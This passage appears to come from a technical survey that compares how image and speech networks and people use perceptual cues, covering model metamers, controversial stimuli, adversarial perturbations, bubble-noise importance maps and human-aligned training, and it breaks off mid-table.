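In color vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs from a natural one but produces almost the same activations in some layer of a network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for image and speech networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested many more networks. The procedure has four steps:

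1. Give the network a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and record the activations $A$ of every unit in the chosen layer.
2. Give it an image of random noise and record the activations $A'$ in the same layer.
3. Calculate the mismatch, $\lVert A-A'\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels of the noise image.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. The 2023 experiments used 24,000 repetitions and never changed the network's weights.

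Suppose a unit adds the brightness of two neighboring pixels and passes on only the sum. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.6 then have the same effect as pixels of 0.7 and 0.1, and no later layer can recover the difference. For the same reason, a metamer that matches the dog photograph in one layer also matches it in every later layer, so the network gives both the same label. Earlier layers can still respond differently to the two images.

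The match is never perfect, so the researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its match was better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples.

### What people see and hear

In the 2023 experiments, online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. For speech, they heard two-second clips and picked the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Each person saw or heard only one version of each of 400 originals, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen or heard the original.

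People could usually recognize metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the originals. They did worse with metamers from later layers. Those from the last layers of ordinary image networks looked like noise, and people recognized them at rates near chance. Metamers from the late layers of two speech networks also sounded like noise.

Neither training without labels nor training on repainted photographs solved the problem, although training on repainted photographs greatly raises shape bias. A network can therefore classify cue-conflict images mostly by shape and still have late layers that respond the same way to a dog and a patch of noise.

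Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in both vision and hearing, while training with random changes of the same size did not. For speech, training with adversarial changes to the cochleagram, a spectrogram modeled on the inner ear, worked better than training with adversarial changes to the sound wave. But in every network, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognize than natural images and sounds.

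Robustness itself does not seem to explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Networks that better predicted brain activity did not reliably have more recognizable metamers either.

### Metamers that other networks cannot recognize

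Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks, people tended to recognize metamers from the same layers as other networks did. Much of the difference between networks and people therefore comes from properties specific to individual networks.

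People might have such quirks too. A metamer made from one person's visual system might look like noise to everyone else, but nobody can make one, because that would require measuring and controlling the activity of the person's neurons. The researchers reply that changing the networks' training and architecture reduced their quirks, so a recognition system need not have so many, but this does not show how many quirks people have.

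If the problem is the quirks of individual networks, matching several networks at once should help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this by switching to a different network every few steps of the search. With groups of convolutional networks, this method produced natural-looking, recognizable metamers even from late layers.

The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that leave a network's response unchanged. For late layers of standard networks, these images were further from the originals than metamers were, yet other networks recognized them much more accurately. Metamers generated from noise may therefore be stranger than most images that a network treats as equivalent.

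The main weakness of the metamer test is that its stimuli can be very different from natural ones. Suppose a network recognizes dogs by the shape of the muzzle in every photograph, as people do. Its training never determined how it should respond to static, so some patterns of static may activate its muzzle units. Such a metamer would prove that the network is not a complete model of human vision, but not that it uses a different cue in photographs. Passing the test also proves little. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original.

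### Images on which two models disagree

Researchers can also generate images to decide which of two models is closer to people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that one model assigns to one category and a second model to another. If $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7, the score for an image that A should call a 7 and B a 3 is

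$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

For example, if model A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while model B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7, the score is 0.80. The researchers started from noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and accepted images that scored at least 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, whatever people see in it.

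Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Most of the images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed didn't look like any digit, so people agreed with neither classifier. The model that best predicted people's ratings overall had learned what each digit looks like and classified each image as the digit that best explained it.

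In a second experiment, 60 people rated small images of objects. The best model combined classification with learning which images are probable. The same kind of combination later gave the best match with ClickMe. Two adversarially trained networks ranked next in this experiment. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

These rankings depend on the choice of images. On ordinary digits alone, the classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the model that won overall. In the object experiment, the winning model was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks on the controversial images, so its lead over them came mainly from ordinary photographs. That model also adjusted each image in 20 steps before classifying it, so its training may not be the only reason it did well.

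Testing every pair of models quickly becomes impractical, since 64 models form 2,016 pairs. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) instead looks for two changes to an image that best separate a whole set of models. If each round of human testing eliminated half the candidates, 12 altered images would be enough for 64 models. Choosing stimuli that separate models also works for similarity judgments. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the early layers of different models made similar predictions for random faces, but faces chosen to be controversial clearly separated them.

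### Predictive cues that people do not notice

A tiny adversarial change to an image can make a network label a dog as a cat while people still see a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the change often adds a real cue for "cat", one that predicts the category in ordinary photographs but is too faint for people to notice.

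They define a feature $f$ as any number calculated from an image $x$. With two categories, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst change $\delta$ of an allowed size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the average is 0.6 for the shape of the muzzle and 0.3 for a faint pattern in the fur. If an allowed change can lower the muzzle's average by 0.1 and the fur pattern's by 0.5, the muzzle remains useful at 0.5, but the fur pattern falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong category. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using the fur pattern, because the pattern helps with unaltered photographs.

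To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different category, and changed the label to match. The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, with dogs labeled as cats. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Accuracy on part of ImageNet (9 categories) |
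|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed wrong category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will call ordinary dogs cats. A network can do well on the test only by learning from the faint changes, so those changes must contain cues that also occur in ordinary photographs.

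In another experiment relevant to metamers, the researchers adjusted a randomly chosen image until a late layer of a network responded to it as it did to a different image, such as one of a dog. When they used a standard network, the result still tended to look like the starting image. But new networks trained on such images, each labeled as the image it was matched to, classified ordinary images well. An image that people cannot recognize as a dog can therefore contain cues that predict dogs.

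Adversarial changes often fool several networks, which suggests that networks share some of these cues. This is compatible with metamers often being specific to one network, since two networks can use the same cue and still ignore different things. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial changes that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

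### Do small changes affect people?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

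*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much subtler changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked people which version was more cat-like, and in others which was more truck-like. People's answers depended on the question, so they were not just picking the less distorted picture.

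When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version that the networks favored 52 percent of the time. A network that was not used to create the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time. If people and the network each followed the change on some trials and guessed on the rest, people followed it on 4 percent of trials and the network on 71 percent. The human effect is reliable, but most of what affects the network's choices has no measurable effect on people.

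Some of the effect may come from familiar cues such as faint contours. In a further experiment with changes of up to 16 levels, people preferred images altered with an attention-based network to those altered with a convolutional one. The attention-based network's changes contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with this difference (0.16).

Changes made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs from nine animal categories using ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training. They limited the total change to each photograph, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values. Their main limit was 30, equivalent to changing every value by about 8 percent of the brightness range, whereas two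 ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

People saw each image for 200 milliseconds. When the images were changed using the best adversarially trained network, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed the changes at a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size made with the standard network had little effect, so the size of the change cannot explain the result. People still needed a change about twice as large as the one needed by another network with the same adversarial training.

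The limit applied to the whole image, so the network could concentrate the change in a few places and, for example, draw in a beak. People's answers therefore show that adversarially trained networks respond to some cues that people also use, but not that the networks have stopped using other cues.

Two later studies differ on how human-like robust networks are. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that training CLIP and DINO to resist adversarial changes brought their judgments of image similarity closer to people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust models on controversial images with 60 participants. People's answers were highly predictable from one another, but none of the models agreed with them significantly more often than chance.

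The design partly determines the second result. If two models classify an image differently and a person picks one of their two categories, the person agrees with one model and disagrees with the other. The two models' agreement with people must therefore average 50 percent on the images made for that pair, whatever people see. Chance-level scores for all four models show that none was clearly closer to people than the others, but they don't show that robust models do no better than guessing on other images.

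The controversial images were also found by searching for disagreement between robust models, while many of the changes made by Gaziv and colleagues fooled a second robust network as well as people. Cues that several robust networks share may be closer to human ones than cues specific to a single network. Researchers could test this by altering the same photographs by the same amount, once to make two robust networks agree on a new category and once to make them disagree, and comparing how consistently people's answers match those of either network.

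## Which parts of speech people and recognizers rely on

Many methods from vision also work on sound. Researchers can hide patches of a spectrogram, as they would with a photograph, then compare the patches that help a person with those that help a speech recognizer.

Different speech sounds have different acoustic cues. The mouth and throat amplify some frequencies more than others, and these resonances, called formants, appear in a spectrogram as bands of high energy. The bands shift as the tongue and lips move. A quick shift between a consonant and a vowel is called a formant transition, and the transition of the second-lowest formant helps people tell "aba" from "ada". Voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, helps distinguish "b" from "p". A "t" begins with a short burst of noise as the speaker releases the air, while an "s" is a longer, high-pitched hiss.

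### Weights for frequency bands

Hearing researchers traditionally measured how much each frequency band contributes to recognition, averaged over whole words or sentences. The classic method removes all frequencies above or below a cutoff and records how accuracy changes. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Recognizing Monosyllabic Words* describes two alternatives. The correlational method keeps all frequencies and correlates the speech-to-noise ratio in each band with whether the listener recognized the words. The compound method plays one band together with four others chosen at random. The methods gave substantially different band weights for the same recordings, much as different attribution methods give different maps for the same image.

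The weights also depend on the background sound. *Band importance for speech-in-speech recognition* reports that people listening in noise relied most on frequencies around 2.6 kHz. When the background was other people talking, they relied on a broader range of low frequencies, including 0.5 to 1.5 kHz. In *Spectral weighting for sentence recognition in steady-state and amplitude-modulated noise*, Shen and Langley (2023) found that listeners gave more weight to 2 kHz and less to 0.25 kHz when the noise grew louder and softer eight times a second than when it was steady. A comparison between people and a recognizer should therefore use the same background for both.

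*Generalizing time-frequency importance functions across noises, talkers, and phonemes* summarizes earlier work by Mandel, Yoho and Healy (2014), in which band weights varied little between listeners but a lot between sets of recordings. They took this as a sign that importance depends on the particular speech sounds, not on frequency in general. A single weight for the band around 4 kHz cannot show whether a listener used the burst of a "t" or the hiss of an "s" half a second later. Researchers need a separate importance map of each recording to distinguish the two.

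### Bubble noise

Mandel and his co-workers adapted the Bubbles method to make such maps. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make noise with the same average spectrum as the recordings, and play it 24 decibels louder than the speech. It then has about 250 times the energy of the speech, and nobody can understand a word.
2. Choose random points in time and frequency.
3. Reduce the noise around each point, by up to 80 decibels at the center, so that the speech is audible through the hole.
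4. Play the mixture and record whether the listener recognizes the speech.
5. Repeat with new holes, and correlate how audible each point was with whether the answer was right, using the same estimator as for images.

If hole $i$ is centered at time $t_i$ and frequency $f_i$, the holes together form the pattern

$$B(f,t)=\sum_i \exp\left\{-\frac{(t-t_i)^2}{\sigma_t^2}-\frac{(E(f)-E(f_i))^2}{\sigma_f^2}\right\}$$

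and the level of the noise is

$$N(f,t)=\gamma\,S(f)\,\min\left(1,\frac{10^{-80/20}}{B(f,t)}\right)$$

Here $S(f)$ is the average spectrum of the speech, $\gamma$ sets the overall loudness, and $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_f$ set the size of the holes. The function $E(f) = 21.4\log_{10}(0.00437f+1)$ converts frequency to a scale that follows the ear's ability to separate neighboring frequencies. At the center of a single hole, $B$ is 1 and the noise falls by the full 80 decibels. The reduction is 60 decibels halfway to the edge and zero at the edge.

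The holes are large compared with many speech cues. At its widest, each one lasts 350 milliseconds and covers 7 units of the ear's frequency scale, so a hole centered at 1,000 Hz extends from about 610 to 1,560 Hz. Mandel and colleagues chose the smallest size that did not add audible artifacts. One hole often uncovers both a burst and the vowel that follows it, and separating their effects requires many trials with randomly placed holes.

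To find out whether the maps carry over to new recordings, they had eight people identify nonsense words such as "ada", "ata" and "ava". Each recording appeared in 200 different mixtures. They then trained a classifier to predict, from the noise alone, whether a person had answered correctly. On a new recording of the same word by the same talker, it was right 63 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the word, against 50 percent for guessing. But it was also right 57 to 64 percent of the time on recordings of different words. All the words had a consonant between two "a" sounds, so the classifier had probably learned in large part that the middle of the word matters. Its predictions were significantly better on the same word than on other words for only three of the six words.

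### People and two recognizers on the same eight sentences

Trinh and Mandel used bubble noise to compare people with recognizers directly. The recordings came from GRID, a collection of short commands such as "Bin red in E two again". The researchers chose eight easily confused commands spoken by a single talker, and listeners picked from a list the one they had heard.

The researchers adjusted the number of holes after every answer, separately for each sentence, to keep people well above chance but far from perfect. People needed 18 to 24 holes per sentence. One expert familiar with bubble noise listened to 1,600 mixtures, and three newcomers together listened to about 1,600 more, so about half of the human data reflects the expert's habits.

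A conventional recognizer has two main parts. The acoustic model estimates which speech sound each short slice of the recording contains, and the language model estimates which sequences of words are likely. Trinh and Mandel compared two acoustic models. The older, a Gaussian mixture model, describes each speech sound with a combination of bell curves. The newer, a time-delay neural network, combines information from neighboring slices over longer and longer stretches. They trained both on GRID sentences mixed with household noise, with no recordings of the test talker. The language model allowed only the eight test sentences, so the recognizers had the same choices as the human listeners.

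People relied on cues that phoneticians would expect: the start of "white" and "red", where the formants glide, the burst of "two", and the first hiss of "six". The second hiss of "six" did not matter consistently, though it was nearly as strong as the first in one recording. For "zero", people used low frequencies in the "z" rather than its hiss.

Some regions were important because of the task rather than the word being identified. Only one of the eight sentences contained "green", so anyone who heard "green" could fill in the rest. The maps for the other words in that sentence therefore tended to highlight "green". Likewise, people could identify the letter R in one sentence from "white" and "six", without hearing the letter.

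The older acoustic model relied largely on regions with little speech energy. For "zero", its map covered frequencies from 4 to 8 kHz, where the word is nearly silent, while people's map covered a region below 1 kHz where the speech is strong. Trinh and Mandel think this model recognized a sentence when the speech and noise together had roughly the right overall spectrum. It could not separate the speech from the noise, so noise where the word should be quiet would make the match worse. They attribute this to its input features, which summarize the spectrum of the whole mixture. But the neural model used the same kind of features at higher resolution, so the type of feature may not fully explain this.

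The neural model's maps were much more like people's than the older model's were. Both the neural model's maps and people's included the region below 1 kHz in one recording of "six" and the region around 2 kHz in the letter R, which the older model did not use. The neural model missed some of the places where silence gives way to a strong sound, such as the start of "two" above 3 kHz. It also missed a change from high to low energy in "six".

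These missing transitions may not be a fixed property of the network, because it was tested in milder noise than people were. Outside the holes, the noise was 24 decibels louder than the speech for people but only 9 decibels louder for the network, so the network's noise had about one thirtieth of the energy. Even so, people got 64 percent of the sentences right and the network got 48 percent. In the milder noise, the strongest parts of the speech may have been partly audible even outside the holes, so a burst could matter less to the network because other cues remained available. Testing people in the milder noise with fewer holes would help show how much the noise changes their map.

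Trinh and Mandel also gave the neural model a language model with all 64,000 GRID sentences. Its maps then included many regions with little speech energy. In one sentence, the map for "six" included a patch before the first word, which could be a false alarm like those in bubbles images. With the larger language model, the neural model reached about 50 percent accuracy only when the noise was no louder than the speech, so the change in the maps could come from the noise level as much as from the language model.

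### A sentence from a meeting

In a second experiment, Trinh and Mandel compared only recognizers, using 1,000 mixtures of a sentence from AMI, a collection of about 100 hours of recorded meetings. They tested two versions of the older acoustic model and three neural ones, two of which had a memory that carries information forward through time. The older models again relied more on regions with little speech energy, spread over a wide range of frequencies, while the neural models relied more on strong, low-frequency regions. Replacing the standard language model with a neural one hardly changed the maps, although the neural one predicted words in the meetings better.

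Recognizers whose maps differed also tended to differ in accuracy on particular words. Trinh and Mandel suggest that a recognizer might therefore do better in noise if it relied on the regions people use. But the method itself could produce part of this connection, because its correlations depend on accuracy as well as on the cues. The evidence also comes from only one sentence, without human listeners, which is a narrow basis for a claim about noisy speech in general.

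### Testing the maps on 100 sentences

Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, used one neural recognizer and 100,000 mixtures to make maps for 100 AMI sentences. They then ran a test similar to deletion tests for images. In one version, they covered everything except the points that mattered for a given word, and in the other, they covered only those points. If a map is good, only the chosen word should be recognizable in the first version, and all the other words but not the chosen one should be recognizable in the second.

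Let $a_w$ and $a_o$ be the accuracy on the chosen word and the average accuracy on the others when only the marked points remain, and $a'_w$ and $a'_o$ the same accuracies when those points are covered. With $e_{\text{kept}}$ and $e_{\text{covered}}$ as the shares of the speech energy that the two versions keep and cover, the score is

$$\frac{a_w-a_o}{e_{\text{kept}}}+\frac{a'_o-a'_w}{e_{\text{covered}}}$$

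In an invented example, a map marks 11 percent of the energy. With only that part audible, the recognizer gets the chosen word right 29 percent of the time and the other words 4 percent. With that part covered, it gets the chosen word right 40 percent of the time and the other words 80 percent. The score is 0.25/0.11 + 0.40/0.11, or about 5.9.

The bubble maps scored 6.5 at their best, compared with 4.7 for a simple map that marks the loudest points within each word. With 89 percent of the speech energy masked, the recognizer got the chosen word right 29 percent of the time with the bubble maps and 22 percent with the loudness maps. The bubble maps are therefore modestly more faithful than the loudness maps, but the recognizer still missed most words at this level of masking. The score also divides by energy, which favors maps that mark quiet regions.

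Quiet regions can still be informative to a recognizer, and the same may be true for people. The recognizer identified the word "actually" even when the only noise-free part lay between 400 and 3,200 Hz, where that recording had little energy. A silent gap in the right place can rule out other words, as long as noise does not fill it.

The best significance threshold in this experiment was about 0.00000005, far stricter than the 0.01 used in the comparison with people. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because this experiment used 1,000 mixtures per sentence instead of 400, and more trials produce smaller p-values. Still, the difference suggests that the maps in the human comparison may mark many points that matter little. Playing people only the points from their own map, and then only those from the recognizer's map, would test both maps directly.

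### Noise that makes "aba" sound like "ada"

Bubble noise uncovers parts of the speech, while another approach leaves the speech audible throughout and relies on chance fluctuations in the noise, as in the experiments with the letters E and F. If the noise happens to be strong where a formant of "ada" would begin, people may hear "ada" even when the recording is "aba". The resulting importance map, called an auditory classification image, shows which answer the energy at each point favors, whereas a bubble map shows only whether hearing a point helps.

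Osses and Varnet (2024), in *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations*, used one recording of "aba" and one of "ada". Twelve people each completed 4,000 trials in each of three kinds of noise, which took five or six two-hour sessions. The researchers adjusted the level of the speech to keep people about 71 percent correct. They then predicted each answer from the noise alone, without using which word was present or how loud it was:

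$$P(\text{"aba"}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot N+c)}}$$

Here $N$ is the energy of the noise at 5,504 points in time and frequency, $w$ holds the weight of each point, and $c$ is the person's general preference for one answer. There were more weights than trials, so the researchers built the map from smooth blobs and favored solutions with few blobs.

The largest weights were at the start of the second syllable, where the first and second formants begin. Fluctuations in the noise explained 8.1 percent of people's answers in white noise and up to 13.3 percent in noises with stronger fluctuations. Of the 36 maps, 27 predicted new answers from the same person better than chance. The formants could still matter a lot despite the low percentages, because the predictions ignored the speech itself, which let people answer correctly most of the time.

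Osses and Varnet also tested an artificial listener, which models the ear and then compares each sound with stored templates of "aba" and "ada". Its results led to similar conclusions. The two words differ mainly in their formants around the consonant, so a recognizer could give that region a large weight without processing speech as people do. A better test would be whether the recognizer uses one of the weaker cues that only some participants seemed to use, such as the second formant at the end of the first syllable or the release burst near 8 kHz.

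### Equal accuracy in fluctuating noise

Recognizers have often needed much clearer speech than people do. Trinh and Mandel cite a comparison with moving talkers in which a recognizer needed speech 12 decibels stronger, relative to the noise, to match people's accuracy. The difference was 13 decibels in another comparison, which varied accent and dialect.

The gap between people and recognizers can almost disappear if a recognizer trains on the noise it will encounter. Spille and Meyer (2017), in *Listening in the Dips*, tested neural recognizers and eight people with normal hearing on sentences in steady or fluctuating noise. They measured the ratio of speech to noise at which each recognized half of the speech. On average, the ratios for people and recognizers differed by only 0.4 decibels.

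The researchers then used relevance propagation, an attribution method, to find which parts of the sound mattered to the recognizers. These were either peaks in the speech or dips in the noise. Spille and Meyer concluded that similar cues matter to people and recognizers, because people are also known to listen for speech during dips in the noise.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison with bubble noise, because it uses an importance map only for the recognizers. Speech is clearest at its peaks and in the dips of the noise, so any person or recognizer that succeeds will tend to use those places. Within one dip, a person might still use a formant transition while a recognizer uses the steady part of the vowel. A further test could measure a recognizer's band weights in the same two noises that Shen and Langley used. People's weights shifted toward 2 kHz when the noise fluctuated, and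 a recognizer that relies on the same cues should show the same shift.

### Sounds that change with their neighbors

Importance maps show which parts of a recording matter, but a listener also has to interpret each part using the sounds around it. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the lips are already closing for the "p". Listeners usually compensate and hear "clean", but this depends on the next sound. They are less likely to hear "clean" in "cleam spoon", because nothing in "spoon" would turn the "n" into an "m".

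In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) gave recordings of this kind to wav2vec 2.0. This network first learns to identify hidden stretches of untranscribed recordings, then learns to transcribe speech. It had no separate language model. The recordings came from an earlier study with 26 American listeners and covered 16 words, each in three carrier sentences per condition.

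Like people, the network restored the intended consonant more often when the next sound could explain the change. But it also restored the consonant in about 40 percent of recordings like "cleam spoon", where the next sound could not explain it, and overall it did so more often than people. It may have relied partly on English vocabulary, since "cleam" is not an English word. For instance, when the speaker said "wep pants" for "wet pants", the network output "wept". Familiar word pairs explain some of the results, but the network also restored "mad brother", which never occurred in its transcribed training data.

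A second experiment used pairs of real words, which removed the clue that nonwords had given. In "a quick rum picks you up", the speaker could have meant "run" or "rum". The network now mostly wrote the word that matched the sound, and the next consonant made less difference. When an earlier sentence mentioned starting the day with a burst of activity, people were more likely to consider "run", as long as the next sound could have turned its "n" into an "m". The earlier sentence did not affect the network. Whisper, a recognizer that also predicts the next piece of text, restored the intended consonant more often in a preliminary test but did not use the earlier sentence either.

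People and the network both used the neighboring sound, but only people used the meaning of the earlier sentence. The size of the difference is harder to judge because the tasks differed. In the experiment with "rum", the network wrote a transcript, while people decided whether a word on a screen was a real word. The researchers then used people's reaction times to infer what they had heard.

Pouw and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell "n" from "m" in each layer's responses. When the network transcribed "cleam" as "clean", its early and middle layers still represented an "m", and only the last layers shifted to "n". When it transcribed the word as "cleam", all layers represented an "m". Further experiments that changed the network's internal responses suggested that it needed very little of the surrounding sound to make this shift.

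### Tones in Mandarin

Context also changes the pitch of a syllable. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, and a low, falling tone starts higher after a syllable that ends high, which makes it resemble the high, falling tone. People compensate for this, so they hear an ambiguous syllable as the low tone rather than the high one more often after a high ending than after a low ending. Without a preceding syllable, they hear the low tone at a rate between the two.

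In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) tested two versions of wav2vec 2.0 for this effect. One had only learned from 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin, while the other had also trained on 178 hours of transcribed speech. The researchers changed the pitch of real syllables in 14 steps from the high tone to the low tone, and produced about 192,000 recordings. For each recording $X$, they compared the network's response with its responses to the two ends of the scale:

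$$\text{similarity to the high tone} = 1-\frac{D(X,\text{high})}{D(X,\text{high})+D(X,\text{low})}$$

$D$ is the distance between two responses. If a syllable's response is 0.2 from the high tone and 0.3 from the low tone, its similarity to the high tone is 0.6. If the network compensates as people do, this similarity should fall after a high ending and rise after a low one.

The version without transcripts showed no compensation in any layer. In the later layers of the version with transcripts, ambiguous syllables moved slightly toward the low tone after a steady high tone. But this shift was much smaller than in people, and a rising tone, which also ends high, acted more like a falling tone.

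When the researchers trained classifiers to identify the tone from each layer, the results looked more human. The closest match came from a middle layer of the version trained on transcripts. But the classifiers failed on syllables without context, and for that version they strongly favored the high, falling tone whatever the pitch. They had learned from syllables inside whole sentences, so isolated syllables may have been too unfamiliar. Kirby and colleagues also warn that a classifier can pick up correlations in the data, so its success does not show that the network itself uses the tone categories.

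Earlier studies had found that networks trained without transcripts show human-like effects of context for consonants such as "r" and "l". Kirby and colleagues suggest that tones are harder because many other things affect pitch, including the speaker's voice and the intonation of the sentence. Whether a network compensates like a person thus seems to depend on the cue as well as the training, so a network that does so for "cleam pan" may not do so for tones.

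### Following one voice among several

In a crowded room, a listener also has to decide which voice the cues belong to. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) built a network for this task. It receives a short sample of one person's voice, then a mixture of that voice with other sounds, and has to identify the word that the person says in the middle of the mixture.

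The network stores its average response to the sample and uses it to turn features up or down in the mixture. If $m_i$ is the average response of feature $i$ to the sample and $a_i$ its response to the mixture, the next stage receives

$$a_i' = g(m_i)\,a_i$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve that the network learns for each stage. A feature that responds strongly to a deep voice, for example, gets a high gain when the sample is a deep voice. The researchers trained ten networks with different architectures to recognize words, and never trained them on people's answers.

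The networks' average accuracy was close to that of 195 people across different levels and kinds of background sound. Both people and networks did better when the competing talker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English. Both sometimes reported the competing talker's word by mistake, more often when that talker was louder or of the same sex. Whispering removes the pitch of the voice, and both had much more trouble separating two talkers when everyone whispered, though people understood a single whispering talker about as well as normal speech.

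The networks also used location. In simulated rooms, they benefited when the voices came from different directions, and even from an echo-like illusion that makes a competing voice seem to come from elsewhere. Griffith and colleagues used the networks to predict two effects that nobody had clearly established in people. The networks benefited much more from horizontal separation between voices than from vertical separation, and they needed less separation when the target voice was straight ahead than when it was to one side. Experiments with 33 and 28 people confirmed both predictions, although people were somewhat more accurate than the networks overall and improved with practice.

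Predicting new human results is more convincing than matching old ones, because the researchers could not have adjusted the networks to fit data that did not yet exist. Networks without the built-in gains matched people less well, so training on the task alone was not enough to produce the closest match.

Griffith and colleagues suggest that some human mistakes are inevitable when two voices are similar, since networks optimized for the task make them too. But this doesn't show that the mistakes are inevitable, because another architecture might separate similar voices that both people and these networks confuse.

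The results also do not show which moments and frequencies the networks used to recognize each word. Metamers from other speech networks sounded like noise to people, even though those networks recognized ordinary words well. To identify the moments and frequencies used, researchers could cover a mixture of two voices with bubble noise, which has holes in it, and test whether people and the networks use the same glimpses of the target voice.

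### Bubble noise and current recognizers

Nobody appears to have published a bubble-noise comparison of people with recognizers from 2025 or 2026. Trinh and Mandel tested an earlier generation of neural recognizers, which had separate acoustic and language models. They proposed end-to-end systems, which learn the whole task at once, as a subject for future work. Even the 2026 study of Mandarin tones used wav2vec 2.0, a design from 2020, so it is unclear whether current recognizers still miss transitions from silence to speech.

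Accuracy alone cannot show which parts of the speech signal people and recognizers rely on. Some recent speech-based language models match or exceed people on clean speech from a single talker, but often struggle to follow one talker when two people talk at once. Neural recognizers tolerate some distortions of time and frequency much as people do, but fail on others that people can handle.

Repeating the experiment would be fairly easy because bubble noise requires only a recognizer's answers, not its weights. The eight GRID sentences required 3,200 mixtures for each recognizer. It would be harder to prevent a recognizer with a strong language model from guessing words masked by the noise, as people did with "green". Using sentences in which every word is equally likely given the others would reduce this guessing. Testing people and recognizers at several shared noise levels would then show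 whether any remaining differences come from the cues they use or from how much speech they can recognize through the noise.

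## Training networks to use human cues

Comparing trained networks with people can show that they rely on different cues, but not why. The 84 networks in the ClickMe comparison differed in architecture, size, training images and training method all at once. To separate these factors, researchers can train one architecture twice on the same photographs, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that encourages it to use human cues. If the second network's cues are more like people's and it is just as accurate, neither the architecture nor the task forced the first network to use other cues. A failure would be less informative, because the training method might have been poor.

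### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues designed such a push, which they call the neural harmonizer. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the harmonizer adds a comparison with people's ClickMe maps to this number. For a photograph $x$ with human map $\phi$, the loss is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lVert z\big(P_i(g(x))\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

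The middle term is the ordinary classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_j$ that discourages the network from memorizing its training images.

The first term measures the distance between the two maps. The network's map $g(x)$ is its plain gradient. $P_i$ produces smaller, blurrier copies of a map, starting with the original. At full size, a gradient peak just beside the spot that people marked would count as a miss, but in the blurrier copies the two overlap. The function $z$ subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it does not matter that gradients and marks have different scales. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. Here are the steps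 for an invented photograph with only four squares:

| Map | Ears | Muzzle | Legs | Lawn |
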